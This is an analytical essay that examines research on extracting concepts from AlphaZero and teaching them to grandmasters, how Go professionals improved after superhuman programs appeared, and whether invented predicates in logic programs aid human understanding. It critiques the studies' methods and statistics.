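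Finding prototypes proves little by itself. If a random vector had an independent 50% chance of passing each of five comparisons, it would pass all five in about one in 32 positions, or more than 900 of the 30,000. It would probably pass more often, since neighbouring positions in a line are similar.

*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* tests concepts people already know, using labelled positions or puzzles. In one of the two layers, the conditions held on new examples 99% of the time for whether a particular piece was present, 92% for themes from a collection of strategic puzzles, and 76% for Stockfish's evaluation terms. Ten examples were often enough for a piece. Pushing AlphaZero's activations slightly along the vector for a strategic theme could help it solve puzzles on that theme, so the network seems to use at least some of these vectors.

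This is good evidence that the method can recover a concept from examples that share it. Finding new concepts was harder because each vector started from a single position, and nobody knew whether it had anything in common with the others.

### Where AlphaZero's games had more variety

To decide which layers to search, the researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and 17,184 from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network. They then compared the ranks of the two sets of activations. The rank of a set is the number of independent directions it contains. For example, the vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0) have rank 2 because the third is the sum of the other two.

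| | Human games | AlphaZero's games | Maximum possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| Layer 19, the last before the two outputs separate | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| Layer 23, on the way to the policy output | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

In layer 19, activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 412 more independent directions than those from human games, so at least 412 directions lie outside the space that human games spanned. The inputs from the two sets of games had almost the same rank, so Schut and colleagues conclude that a greater variety of positions did not cause the difference. They use rank as a rough proxy for the number of concepts, and take the result as a sign that M−H, the knowledge AlphaZero has and humans lack, is not empty.

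The ranks are limited evidence for that reading. Rank counts weak and strong directions equally, whether or not they help anyone play chess. The comparison also gives only totals, so it doesn't rule out directions that appear in human games but not in AlphaZero's. And two sets of boards can have the same input rank but differ in how often unusual combinations of pieces occur. The comparison was a sensible way to choose layers, but it can't identify any new concept.

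### Vectors that could teach a weaker network

If a vector stands for useful knowledge, its prototypes should help another player. The researchers tested this with the finished AlphaZero as the teacher and an earlier saved version as the student:

1. Divide the vector's prototypes at random into a training set and a test set.
2. Pick the latest saved version whose top move matches the teacher's in fewer than 20% of the test positions.
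3. Train this student to copy the teacher's move probabilities on the training set.
4. Count how often the two now agree on the test set.

Other students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, again with the teacher's move probabilities, and improved much less. In the published examples, 50 passes through a small set of prototypes brought a student to a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary self-play training.

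Only 2.4% of the vectors passed this stage. Schut and colleagues link the loss of the rest to the 20% rule for choosing a student. Presumably, for most vectors, the available earlier versions of AlphaZero already chose too many of the right moves, which would make those vectors poor candidates for something AlphaZero learned late.

The comparison with random positions is the best safeguard in the method, because it rules out the possibility that any lesson from a stronger player would have worked as well. But students who trained on prototypes also improved more on random positions than students who trained on random positions did, so the prototypes were good chess lessons in general. A set of unusually instructive positions could therefore pass the test even if no single idea connected them. The student was also an earlier version of the same network, and a person may find quite different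 things easy to learn.

### Vectors that fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games

The next filter asked how well each vector could be rebuilt from directions that occur in the two sets of games. Let h₁, h₂, … be the main directions in the activations from human games, and a₁, a₂, … the main directions from AlphaZero's games. With *k* directions from each set, the novelty score is

min ‖v − (β₁h₁ + … + βₖhₖ)‖² − min ‖v − (γ₁a₁ + … + γₖaₖ)‖²,

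where each minimum is over the best choice of the multipliers β or γ. The first term is the error left after rebuilding *v* from human games, and the second is the error left after rebuilding it from AlphaZero's.

Suppose v = (3, 4, 0) and we use one direction from each set. If the human direction lies along the first axis, its closest approximation to v is (3, 0, 0), which leaves (0, 4, 0), a squared error of 16. If AlphaZero's direction lies along the second axis, its closest approximation is (0, 4, 0), which leaves (3, 0, 0), a squared error of 9. The score is 16 − 9 = 7, and a positive score means that the directions from AlphaZero's games approximate the vector better than those from human games.

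The researchers used the same number of directions, *k*, from both sets so that the higher rank of AlphaZero's games would not determine the result. They kept a vector only if its score was positive for every *k* they tried. This removed 27.1% of the remaining vectors, leaving 17 or 18 of every original 1,000.

The score compares the positions people reach with the positions AlphaZero reaches, using activations from AlphaZero's network for both. This is narrower than measuring whether a concept is new to people. A grandmaster might understand a plan but seldom get a position that calls for it, and the plan could still score as new. The score may also be biased in AlphaZero's favour, because every candidate vector came from AlphaZero's games. Scoring vectors found in human games by the same method would show how large that bias is.

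The method can also miss concepts, because it assumes that each one corresponds to a single direction. Linear probes missed Othello-GPT's "black" and "white" discs for the same reason. Because of this limit, which Schut and colleagues acknowledge, the concepts they kept are not necessarily a typical sample of what AlphaZero might have learned.

### Four grandmasters and thirteen concepts

The four players were Vladimir Kramnik, Gukesh Dommaraju, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, whom *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* thanks by name. Three were rated between 2700 and 2800, and the fourth between 2600 and 2700. The researchers chose players this strong because they thought knowledge beyond what humans already have would be easiest to teach to people who know the most.

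Each player received three or four concepts that the others did not get, and worked at home through three phases:

1. In two hours, find the best move in four puzzles for each concept.
2. In one hour, study the same puzzles with AlphaZero's chosen line and its main alternatives.
3. In two hours, solve four new puzzles for each concept.

Nobody told the players which puzzles shared a concept or described any concept to them, so they had to learn from the examples alone. The researchers randomly divided the puzzles between the first and last phases. They counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, unless the player's notes gave a wrong reason for it.

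| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

Every grandmaster improved, and together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 afterwards. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The journal article gives the fourth player's gain as 6 percentage points, but its fractions give 9. The 2023 preprint lists that player's score in the last phase as 44%, which fits 7 of 16.

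The players solved a quarter of the puzzles before any teaching, even though the concepts had passed a filter for novelty. Three of the four grandmasters could already find some of the moves, with reasoning that the researchers accepted. Either the concepts overlapped with what the players knew, or more familiar ideas sometimes led to the same move.

In one of AlphaZero's concepts, space and active pieces matter more than winning back a lost pawn. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle, which was to advance the pawn in front of White's king. In a later puzzle, the same player considered AlphaZero's move but rejected it because Black's rook seemed able to hold on to the extra material. In AlphaZero's analysis, that rook was badly placed. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* concludes that the player did not learn this concept and might have needed more examples.

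### A bishop move that provokes a pawn

In one of the better results, a grandmaster went from solving none of four puzzles on a concept to solving two of four. In the first of these puzzles, White has a bishop to bring into the game. The grandmaster put it on e3, the natural square, which is close to the centre.

AlphaZero put the bishop on g5 instead, further along the same diagonal. Black can attack it by pushing a pawn to h6, and the bishop then retreats to e3. White now has the position the grandmaster wanted, with Black to move, except that the black pawn is on h6.

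That pawn matters because Black is about to castle, a move that takes the king to the same side of the board to shelter behind its pawns. With one of them on h6, the shelter is looser. In one line from the search, the difference decides the game:

1. Black castles. The players exchange knights in the centre, and White's queen captures a pawn there.
2. Black moves a knight out of the way of a bishop, which now attacks the queen.
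3. White ignores the threat and captures the knight.
4. Black takes the queen, and White takes the bishop.

White has given up a queen, which players value at nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth six together. White has no immediate checkmate and continues bringing pieces into play. Schut and colleagues report that White stands better because Black's king is exposed. If the pawn were still on its original square, White would be losing.

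After seeing the solution, the grandmaster wrote that the bishop move "is clever as it provokes h6", and added that White could later attack the h6 pawn with pawns. The researchers say that provoking a weakness is a well-known idea, and they think the quiet queen sacrifice that the weakness allows may be new. But the sacrifice appears only in a side line, which Black can avoid. In the main line that the grandmaster studied, the queens stay on the board and White is slightly better, so the grandmaster may have learned only the familiar part of the idea.

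### What the examples have in common

In another puzzle for the same concept, White makes a modest queen move that stops a knight from advancing and prepares a pawn push in front of White's own king, which players normally avoid because it exposes the king. The grandmaster missed this too. In the two puzzles the grandmaster solved after the lesson, one bishop ties an enemy rook to the defence of a pawn and another discourages a pawn advance.

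Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using the opponent's weaknesses to improve one's own pieces and restrain the opponent's plans. This description fits all four positions, but also a large share of the good moves in any book of grandmaster games. They admit that it may not be clear exactly what the examples share, or why they form a single concept for AlphaZero.

They tried to define the concept by linking it to known ones. For each vector, they calculated which others tended to be present in the same positions. This concept was most strongly linked to space (the amount of the board a player controls) and to recapturing pieces. These links narrow the meaning only a little, because links were common across the full network, which contained 180,609 of the 625,681 possible links, or 29%.

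AlphaZero may still group these positions for a good reason that nobody has yet put into words. But the positions could also have little in common beyond calling for strong, quiet moves. One test would be to mix the prototypes of two concepts and ask grandmasters who had studied both to sort them. If they had learned two distinct ideas, they should do better than chance, even if they couldn't name either idea.

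The researchers suggest that AlphaZero and the grandmasters differ because people learn rules about which ideas matter in which positions, such as "bring the king to safety early", and then overlook moves that break those rules. AlphaZero learned without such rules and switches between plans more freely. It puts less weight on material and often uses both sides of the board at once. If they are right, much of what the study found in M−H consists of known ideas in unexpected combinations, which would still count as superhuman knowledge under the researchers' broad definition.

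### Learning a concept or learning how AlphaZero plays

The scores could have risen without anyone learning the particular concepts. After studying a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, a strong player may notice that the answer tends to be a quiet, surprising move and start looking for such moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but consider it less likely for players who routinely search for unusual ideas.

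The study compared students trained on a concept with students trained on random positions, but it made no such comparison for the grandmasters. Schut says it had no baseline for improvement on a concept the players had not studied, so a more general kind of learning could explain their gains. A few extra puzzles from an untaught concept in each phase would have helped separate general learning from learning of the taught concepts. If scores on those puzzles had also risen from a quarter to nearly a half, that would have suggested the grandmasters had learned AlphaZero's style rather than the specific concepts.

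Schut adds that such general learning would still be useful, since chess programs play better than people. That is fair if the aim is to improve grandmasters, but it doesn't support the claim that a vector in layer 19 corresponds to an idea a person can acquire.

At least one participant, Kramnik, also knew AlphaZero well, having co-written McGrath and colleagues' study of it. The scores are anonymous, so readers cannot tell whether he did better than the others.

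### AlphaZero's move as the answer key

Players got credit only for choosing AlphaZero's move, even though some puzzles had several reasonable answers. The researchers checked that AlphaZero evaluated each puzzle position reliably, but they didn't require its move to be clearly better than the alternatives. They worried that such a rule would leave mostly short tactical puzzles and exclude the interesting strategic ones.

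The preprint presents one of these positions as a failure of the selection method. AlphaZero shuffles a rook in a drawn endgame, where a grandmaster preferred other moves that seem to draw just as well. In another position, AlphaZero makes a pawn move that forces a draw at once. The grandmaster objected that nobody would choose this move in a real game, because Black was in no danger and could keep playing in the hope of a mistake. AlphaZero chooses moves as if its opponent plays as well as it does, and doesn't distinguish between an easy draw and a hard one. A player who chose a different move in one of these positions lost a point despite understanding the position.

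Some of AlphaZero's moves may also depend more on calculation than on concepts. In one puzzle, it moves White's queen away to a corner while Black prepares to attack White's king. The move works only because of a tactical defence three moves later. The grandmaster said the danger to the king would have been too worrying. The researchers wanted to separate knowledge from computing power, but their vectors come from lines selected by a search of many positions, and a vector can't show how much of the choice was due to the search.

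Scoring answers by whether they matched AlphaZero's move could also hide some learning. In the last phase, grandmasters often mentioned that move in their notes but played something else, and the researchers counted those answers as wrong. The players may have recognised the new idea without trusting it. Giving partial credit in both phases for mentioning AlphaZero's move would have revealed this.

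### A standard error that looks too small

The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, which Schut and colleagues report with a standard error of 0.12 and call statistically significant. A standard error estimates how much an average would vary if researchers repeated the study many times. The gain would be about seven times the standard error, which is remarkable for 13 concepts with four puzzles each per phase.

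The published counts don't seem to allow it. The players solved 11 more puzzles in total, and 11 divided by 13 is 0.85. Two concepts lost at least one puzzle each, so the eight that improved must have gained at least 13 between them. The most even way to do this is five gains of two and three gains of one. The usual calculation then runs as follows:

- The squares of the 13 changes add up to 5 × 4 + 3 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 25.
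- Subtracting 11²/13 leaves 15.7, the total squared distance from the average.
- The standard deviation is √(15.7/12), or 1.14.
- The standard error is 1.14/√13, or 0.32.

Any other set of changes that fits the counts would give a larger number. Schut repeats 0.12 alongside the same results without showing the calculation. A missing square root may explain the figure, since 0.32² is 0.10 and slightly more uneven changes would bring the square to about 0.12, but this is a guess.

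The correction weakens the result but doesn't overturn it. The gain of 0.85 is still about 2.7 times the standard error of 0.32, enough to pass the conventional significance test. But that test treats the 13 concepts as independent, and they came from only four people, each of whom may have had a good or bad second session. A simpler test counts only whether the score for each concept rose or fell. If both were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would happen about 11% of the time.

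Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and say that a larger one would be needed to draw statistical conclusions. The 13 concepts were only about a tenth of those their method found. They have published the puzzles from the human experiment, so another group could give them to more players and include the missing comparison. That group could not search AlphaZero again for the vectors, because the program and its games remain proprietary, but it could try the same method on Leela Chess Zero, a similar network that is open.

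## What have Go players learned from programs that cannot explain themselves?

The grandmasters who worked with Schut and colleagues had only a few hours to study AlphaZero's moves. Since 2017, professional Go players have trained with programs stronger than any human, and tens of thousands of recorded games show how their play has changed. These programs give moves and estimated winning chances but no reasons, so players had to work out the reasons themselves or copy the moves without understanding them.

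### Move 37

In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a shoulder hit at move 37. A shoulder hit is a stone placed diagonally next to an opposing stone, on the side nearer the centre, to press it towards the edge. AlphaGo played on the fifth line from the edge, against Lee's stone on the fourth. Players normally used shoulder hits one line lower. A shoulder hit on the fifth line lets the opponent take a wide strip of territory along the edge, which most players thought was too much to give away.

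According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (2022), AlphaGo estimated the chance of a human playing this move at 1 in 10,000. The usual explanation since then has been that the stone's influence over the centre made up for the lost territory.

Go players already knew the shoulder hit, and trading territory for influence is one of the most familiar ideas in the game. Schut and colleagues call AlphaGo's shoulder hit an "exceptionally strong, novel idea". If the usual explanation is right, the novelty was AlphaGo's evaluation that the trade was worth making in this position.

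Calculation probably mattered too. In AlphaZero's search formula, a low policy probability delays exploration of a move. With a probability of 0.0001 and an exploration constant of 1, the exploration bonus for an untried move reaches 0.1 only after a million simulations. AlphaGo's search may not have used this exact formula, but the choice of a move that looked so unlikely at first must have depended heavily on what the search found later. The search also relied on the network's evaluations, which could contain a concept that nobody has named.

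Andy Okun, president of the American Go Association, thought AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, won "by seeing patterns and shapes more deeply" rather than by calculating further than people. His remark, quoted in *Beyond Human* (Fazi, 2020), is an expert's impression of a different program. A single move can't establish a concept, because a concept should be useful in more than one position. If players learned something general from AlphaGo and its successors, their games should have improved.

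### Better moves after 2016

In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) looked for such an improvement in more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. They used only the first 60 moves of each game, where players seem to learn the most from programs.

To score a move, the researchers had KataGo, another superhuman Go program, choose its own move in the same position and estimate the player's chance of winning after each of the two moves. The score is 100 minus the difference in percentage points. If KataGo's move gives a 55% chance of winning and the player's gives 52%, the player scores 97. KataGo should judge ordinary professional positions better than any person, although amateurs have beaten Go programs by exploiting a blind spot.

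Each game's novelty score was 60 minus the number of the move at which it first differed from every earlier game in the collection. A game that first differed at move 10 therefore scored 50.

Move quality changed little between 1950 and 2016, then rose sharply. Novelty had been falling, as one would expect when the stock of past games keeps growing, but it jumped at about the same time. A regression that allowed for differences between players and between stages of the game gives these scores, in percentage points relative to other moves before AlphaGo:

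| Move | Before AlphaGo | After AlphaGo | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First new move of a game | −0.61 | +0.50 | +1.11 |
| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 | +0.60 |

Before AlphaGo, the move where a player departed from known play was usually a little worse than the others. Afterwards, the difference almost disappeared. Shin and colleagues suggest that trying new moves improved players' decisions, but they leave the question of cause open. Players may instead have found better moves that happened to be new.

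Players could also have produced these results by memorising what programs played, so Shin and colleagues ran several checks:

- They removed the moves that matched KataGo's choice, about 40% of the total. The remaining moves still improved.
- They looked at later moves. By move 21, 99% of games have left all earlier ones behind, yet quality also rose for moves 21 to 50.
- They looked at replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's choices. These improved as well.
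- They added 600,000 moves from games between programs, dated just before AlphaGo, so that copied moves would be less likely to count as new. Novelty still jumped.

The checks make it unlikely that players were only reciting whole openings, but they are less able to rule out memorised fragments. A player can use a corner sequence memorised from a program even when the whole-board position is new. A move that differs from KataGo's first choice may still be the first choice of another program the player has studied. The improved replies are the best sign of understanding, though players can also use a program at home to prepare for an opponent's mistakes.

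An influx of stronger players can't explain the rise, because the analysis allowed for each player's usual level. Players who adapted badly may have played fewer recorded games, which could have exaggerated the rise. A bigger problem is that the effect of AlphaGo's ideas is hard to separate from that of better training tools, because both reached the profession within two years.

### Moves alone, or evaluations as well

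Shin, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, tried to separate the effect of seeing a program's moves from the effect of seeing its analysis, based on when each became available. After AlphaGo's victory in March 2016, outsiders could see only its moves. Leela Zero, an open program released in October 2017, also displayed the moves it had considered, the chances of winning after each, and its predicted continuation of the game.

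The study covers 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals between 2014 and 2020. On average, a move left the player's chance of winning 3.52 percentage points lower than Leela Zero's choice would have. This loss hardly changed in the 19 months after AlphaGo's victory, then fell markedly once Leela Zero was available. Play improved in each player's first 50 moves but not visibly from move 51 to move 140, where positions vary more between matches.

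South Korean players doing compulsory military service served as a comparison group. They had little access to the programs, and their moves did not clearly improve over the same period. But they could also play no more than about one tournament a month and were cut off from other professionals, so their lack of access to Leela Zero may not fully explain the result.

*How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023), a separate study of 749,190 moves, also found the largest gains early in the game. The improvement in that study began after an earlier free program came out in early 2017 and reached two percentage points in less than two years, according to *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024). Younger players gained considerably more than older ones. The two studies differ on which program started the change, but in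 both, players improved after they could run a program themselves.

Shin, Kim and Kim describe the additional output as the program's "reasoning processes", which somewhat overstates what it shows. If a program gives one move a 52% chance of winning and another 47%, the player knows which move the program rates higher but not why. A likely continuation helps more, because the player can try a rejected move and see how the program would respond. This lets players ask the "what if" questions that Weld and Bansal wanted explanations to answer.

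Leela Zero also gave players unlimited practice, whereas they had relatively few AlphaGo games to study. We therefore can't tell from the dates whether players needed the evaluations themselves or just many more examples and immediate feedback.

### New corner patterns and old openings

Go players have long relied on joseki, standard corner sequences that should leave both sides about even. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) tracked the first eight alternating moves in each corner in professional games from 2003 to 2021. Older favourites quickly disappeared after the programs arrived. The pattern that became most common had hardly ever occurred before 2017, but its share soon reached 18.7%.

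Players also came to rely on fewer patterns. The four most common ones had made up 8% to 13% of the total each year, but their share rose to 37%. The sum of all the patterns' squared shares, which is 1/*n* for *n* equally common patterns, rose from around 0.005 to 0.05. That is equivalent to going from 200 equally common patterns to 20.

This is consistent with the rise in novelty because the two studies measured different things. Players can build many new openings from a few shared corner patterns. For example, 20 patterns for each of the four corners allow 20⁴, or 160,000, combinations.

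The strongest players changed the most. In 2021, ten patterns accounted for 66.8% of the corner sequences that the top tenth of professionals began, compared with 52.6% for the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues argue that only very skilled players can make full use of the programs, because the programs do not explain their moves. That may be true, but the shares measure how often players used a pattern, and anyone can copy eight moves. The top players may also have spent more time with the programs. Professionals now spend less time on these patterns during a game and more on later moves, as one would expect if they had prepared the patterns in advance.

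Go players followed other people's judgments without full explanations long before they had these programs. In 1996, the great player Go Seigen called a particular eighth move in a popular opening poor. The move had a respectable record of wins, but it vanished from professional play soon afterwards. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025), a study of 118,348 games played between people from 1600 to 2024, reports this case.

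Beheim found that players' choice of the first two moves shifted quickly around 2018 and then settled down, and that the main families of openings were still the ones players had established in the twentieth century. Programs that learned without human games had arrived at many of the same openings. The overlap between machine and human knowledge (M∩H) may therefore be larger than a remark by Ke Jie suggests. Ke Jie, who was the world's top player when he lost 3–0 to a later version of AlphaGo in 2017, concluded that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go", as quoted in *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* (Gobet and Sala, 2019).

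The first two moves are a coarse measure. Just eight combinations cover 90% of the games, and the first two moves can't show a new corner pattern. Beheim also points out that AlphaGo's play would have looked completely alien to players in feudal Japan. Some of what would have been in M−H in 1700 was in M∩H by 2016 because people had discovered it for themselves.

### Working out the reasons

Top-level chess had no comparable jump. Bilalić and colleagues examined 11.6 million moves by elite chess players and found mostly steady improvement over four decades, with no significant effect so far from neural network programs. By the time these appeared, chess players had trained for years with conventional programs that could beat them. The jump in Go may therefore have come mainly from players being able to train with a superhuman program for the first time, whether or not its play contained any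 new concepts.

Experts can still extract reasons from a program's play, but it takes work. In The Gradient's *Reading the Tea Leaves* (2022), the chess grandmaster Matthew Sadler describes running many games between programs from related positions and looking for what the successful ones have in common, such as an exchange of queens. He has also seen software that puts a program's analysis into words, but says it mixes one good insight with about fifty irrelevant ones.

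Sadler also recalls an idea from the team of Magnus Carlsen, then the world chess champion. Carlsen's assistant, Peter Heine Nielsen, said they had reasoned that AlphaZero favored one kind of move and so might favor another. Sadler had studied AlphaZero's games closely and had never seen it use the second idea. The team was clearly doing more than copying, but it may have attributed to AlphaZero a concept the team had invented itself.

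### Passing a discovery from person to person

Game records show what players did but rarely what they understood. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, recorded both in an experiment with 1,155 people. Each participant made ten moves through a network of points, where each link added or subtracted a reward. The best strategy was to accept three losses of 50 early on to reach links worth 400 each:

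3 × (−50) + 7 × 400 = 2,650.

A player who avoided losses could earn at most 2,000, from ten rewards of 200. People dislike losses, so the researchers expected few players to find the better strategy. A small neural network learned it in about five minutes of training.

The researchers formed 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three of the eight first-generation players were copies of the program. Each person in a later generation saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. Learners watched that player solve four networks, copied each solution, and tried the same network themselves. They then solved new networks for the next generation to watch.

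Only one of the 600 people in the all-human populations discovered the strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In all 15 populations with programs in the first generation, people initially picked up the strategy. It survived through every later generation in nine of these populations and died out in the other six. People in these 15 populations scored an average of 405 points more per network than those in the all-human populations in the first generation of learners and 229 more in the last, but these estimates are uncertain enough that the true decline could be small.

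Every network the learners solved for the next generation was new to them, so they were not just repeating a list of moves. In each generation that could learn from others, about 30% to 50% of people in the mixed populations also wrote that they deliberately accepted losses. The next generation did not see these notes, so the strategy spread by demonstration alone. Of the people who did not mention the strategy, some may have followed it without being able to describe it, and others never learned it.

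People could also easily tell whom to copy. In the first generation of learners, 90% chose one of the programs, based only on its score. In Brinkmann and colleagues' computer simulations of similar populations, the machine's discovery persisted when learners copied the best performer, but adding machines made no lasting difference when learners copied someone at random. Professional Go resembles the first case, since everyone knows the programs are stronger.

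However, the strategy required no new concept. Anyone can understand "accept small losses now for larger gains later" once they have seen it work, and the researchers had tuned the task so that people could learn the strategy but would rarely discover it. In pilot experiments, people found the simple strategies without help, but they could not learn and pass on strategies that needed long, exact sequences of moves, even though they could watch every step.

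## Does inventing a concept make a rule easier to understand?

People in Brinkmann and colleagues' experiment could learn the machine's strategy because they already understood losses and gains. An explanation that introduces a new concept gives the reader more to learn, but it may be much shorter. The rule for Nim, for example, becomes much shorter once the reader knows what a nim-sum is. Researchers have tested this trade-off with programs that learn logical rules. Unlike neural networks, these programs print an exact definition of any new terms they create.

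### Defining "parent" once

Inductive logic programming is a form of machine learning that produces if-then rules. For example, a user might supply a list of fathers and mothers, some pairs of people who are grandparent and grandchild, and some pairs who are not. The program then searches for rules that, together with the list, correctly classify every pair.

The rules consist of predicates, which are properties or relations such as "is the father of". With only "father" and "mother" available, "grandparent" takes four rules:

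- X is a grandparent of Y if X is the father of Z and Z is the father of Y.
- X is a grandparent of Y if X is the father of Z and Z is the mother of Y.
- X is a grandparent of Y if X is the mother of Z and Z is the father of Y.
- X is a grandparent of Y if X is the mother of Z and Z is the mother of Y.

Each rule has three literals, or uses of a predicate, which makes 12 in all. In predicate invention, the program adds a predicate that nobody supplied. Here it might add one with the arbitrary name p1:

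- X is a p1 of Y if X is the father of Y.
- X is a p1 of Y if X is the mother of Y.
- X is a grandparent of Y if X is a p1 of Z and Z is a p1 of Y.

This version has seven literals, and most readers will recognise p1 as "parent". Schmid, Zeller and colleagues, in *How does Predicate Invention affect Human Comprehensibility?*, wrote programs for this relation and three others, with and without p1. Counting their literals shows when the new term pays for itself:

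| Relation | Literals without p1 | Literals with p1 |
|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 6 | 7 |
| Grandparent | 12 | 7 |
| Great-grandparent | 32 | 8 |
| Ancestor | 10 | 9 |

"Grandfather" uses p1 only once, so defining p1 adds more literals than it removes. The saving grows quickly with each generation, though. Going back *k* generations takes (*k* + 1) · 2ᵏ literals without p1 and *k* + 5 with it, so defining a great-great-grandparent takes 80 literals without p1 and nine with it.

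A learning system can find p1 by filling in templates, such as "P holds between A and B if Q holds between A and C, and R holds between C and B". It replaces P, Q and R with predicates it already has or with a new one, which it must then define using other templates. It tries small programs first, so it adds a predicate when that lets a shorter program fit the examples.

Predicate invention is usually meant to help the learning system. *Inductive logic programming at 30* (2020) favours smaller programs mainly because most systems struggle to learn large ones. A person may not find the smaller program easier to understand, particularly if an invented predicate such as p1 corresponds to nothing familiar.

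### A new concept in a chess ending

An early chess experiment shows how much a familiar name can help. *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* (Michie and Hayes-Michie, 1988) describes CIGOL, a program that Stephen Muggleton developed. CIGOL had to learn which placements of a white king, white rook and black king are illegal when it is White's turn. A placement is illegal if two pieces share a square, the kings are adjacent, or Black's king is already in check. For each example, CIGOL received only the squares of the pieces and whether the placement was illegal.

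In one session, the user entered two illegal placements, both with the rook on h1. The white king was on c4 and the black king on d5 in one, and they were on c5 and d6 in the other. CIGOL's first proposed rule was that any placement with the kings on the c and d columns and the rook on h1 was illegal. The user rejected it. The next proposed rule was that such a placement was illegal if the kings' rows stood in a new relation, p39. At that point, p39 covered only two pairs of rows, 4 with 5 and 5 with 6. The user named it "adjacent".

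That name implies more than CIGOL had learned. A reader who knows the word will expect p39 to hold between 6 and 7 and between 5 and 4, but the definition covered neither pair. Michie and Hayes-Michie remark that a user in another field might have named the relation "successor", which fits the two known pairs equally well but would exclude the pair 5 and 4.

They thought this procedure guaranteed comprehensible rules, because a person approved and named every new concept. It can guarantee this only for concepts the person recognises. When they ran a version that accepted every suggestion automatically, it usually adopted incorrect generalisations.

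Their larger aim was to find concepts for chess endings that people could not master and then teach those concepts to experts. They chose queen against two bishops, and asked 13 grandmasters to divide a 71-move win into phases. Only three replied, and all three asked the researchers not to make their comments public. The concept-formation experiments covered only illegal placements of three pieces, where chess players already had every concept. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) describes getting machines to invent concepts their designers did not specify as a challenge that is still unresolved.

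New quantities can also improve a program's accuracy without making its rules readable. In *Problem Decomposition and the Learning of Skills*, Michie reports a later attempt at the same task with decision trees. Given only the six coordinates of the pieces, the trees were right at most 67% of the time, no better than always answering "legal". Adding the 15 differences between pairs of coordinates raised this to about 98%, but each tree had about 40 to 50 nodes, and Michie found them opaque. CIGOL's rules were short and clear, although the best of five sets was only 91% accurate. Each difference is easy to understand, but a tree of this kind can't define "adjacent" once and reuse it.

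### Michie's three standards

In 1988, Michie also proposed three standards for machine learning that take account of what people gain from it:

- A weak learner uses data to improve its own performance.
- A strong learner also states what it has learned in explicit symbols.
- An ultra-strong learner also teaches people what it has learned, so that they perform better than they would by studying the examples alone.

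AlphaZero is a weak learner in this sense, even though it plays chess very well. ID3's decision trees for endgames met the strong standard, but chess experts couldn't understand them. To test the ultra-strong standard, researchers need a comparison group that studies the same examples without the machine's explanation. Schut and colleagues' study of grandmasters had no such group.

### Family trees with unfamiliar names

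Schmid and colleagues took the first step towards such a test in April 2016. They defined a program's comprehensibility as how accurately, on average, people can apply it to new cases after studying it briefly. Their participants were cognitive science students in Osnabrück who had taken at least one course in logic programming. The researchers analysed results from 78 of the 87 students who started.

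Each student answered seven questions about each of the four family relations, such as whether the relation held between two given people. The program always called the relation "p", so students had to work out what it meant. Two of each student's four programs used p1. Some students saw the words "father" and "mother", while others saw "q1" and "q2" and an abstract diagram in place of a family tree. The researchers also asked everyone what p and p1 meant, either before or after the other questions.

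Familiar words raised scores by about 1.5 correct answers out of seven for "grandfather" and by about 1.1 for "great-grandparent", though the second effect was just short of statistical significance. There was no clear effect for the other two relations.

The invented predicate, p1, did not help in general. Its best result was for "great-grandparent", where it shortens the program most, and only among students who worked with unfamiliar names and had not yet tried to say what the program meant. They scored about 1.6 points higher with p1, but a difference that large would occur by chance about 9% of the time. Schmid and colleagues call this partial confirmation, which is generous given how many combinations of conditions they could have examined.

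Students who recognised the relation did much better than those who gave it a wrong name:

| Relation | Students who named it correctly, of 78 | Their average score | Average score with a wrong name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 28 | 6.68 | 5.15 |
| Grandparent | 50 | 6.56 | 5.04 |
| Great-grandparent | 54 | 6.76 | 5.78 |
| Ancestor | 32 | 5.75 | 3.08 |

A student who realises that p means "grandparent" can answer from the family tree and ignore the rules. But telling students to look for a name first did not generally raise their scores. Finding the right name may be more a sign of understanding the program than a cause of it.

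Length was also a poor guide to difficulty. "Ancestor" had one of the shorter programs but the lowest scores, probably because its definition refers to itself (an ancestor is a parent, or a parent of an ancestor). But the students always saw it last, so the scores may have been low because they were tired.

The students already knew all of these relations, so the trial tested whether people can recognise a familiar concept behind an arbitrary name, not whether they can learn a new one. Schmid and colleagues left that question for later work.

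### "Grandparent" disguised as chemistry

The same five researchers published a second trial in 2018, with 43 students. They presented the grandparent relation as invented chemistry, in which some pairs of substances reacted and others did not. Twenty-two students tried to find the rule from examples, and only one succeeded. The other 21 then averaged 1.76 correct answers out of seven. After seeing the rules a program had learned, they averaged 5.24. A separate group of 21 students, who saw the rules without first trying to find them, averaged 4.33.

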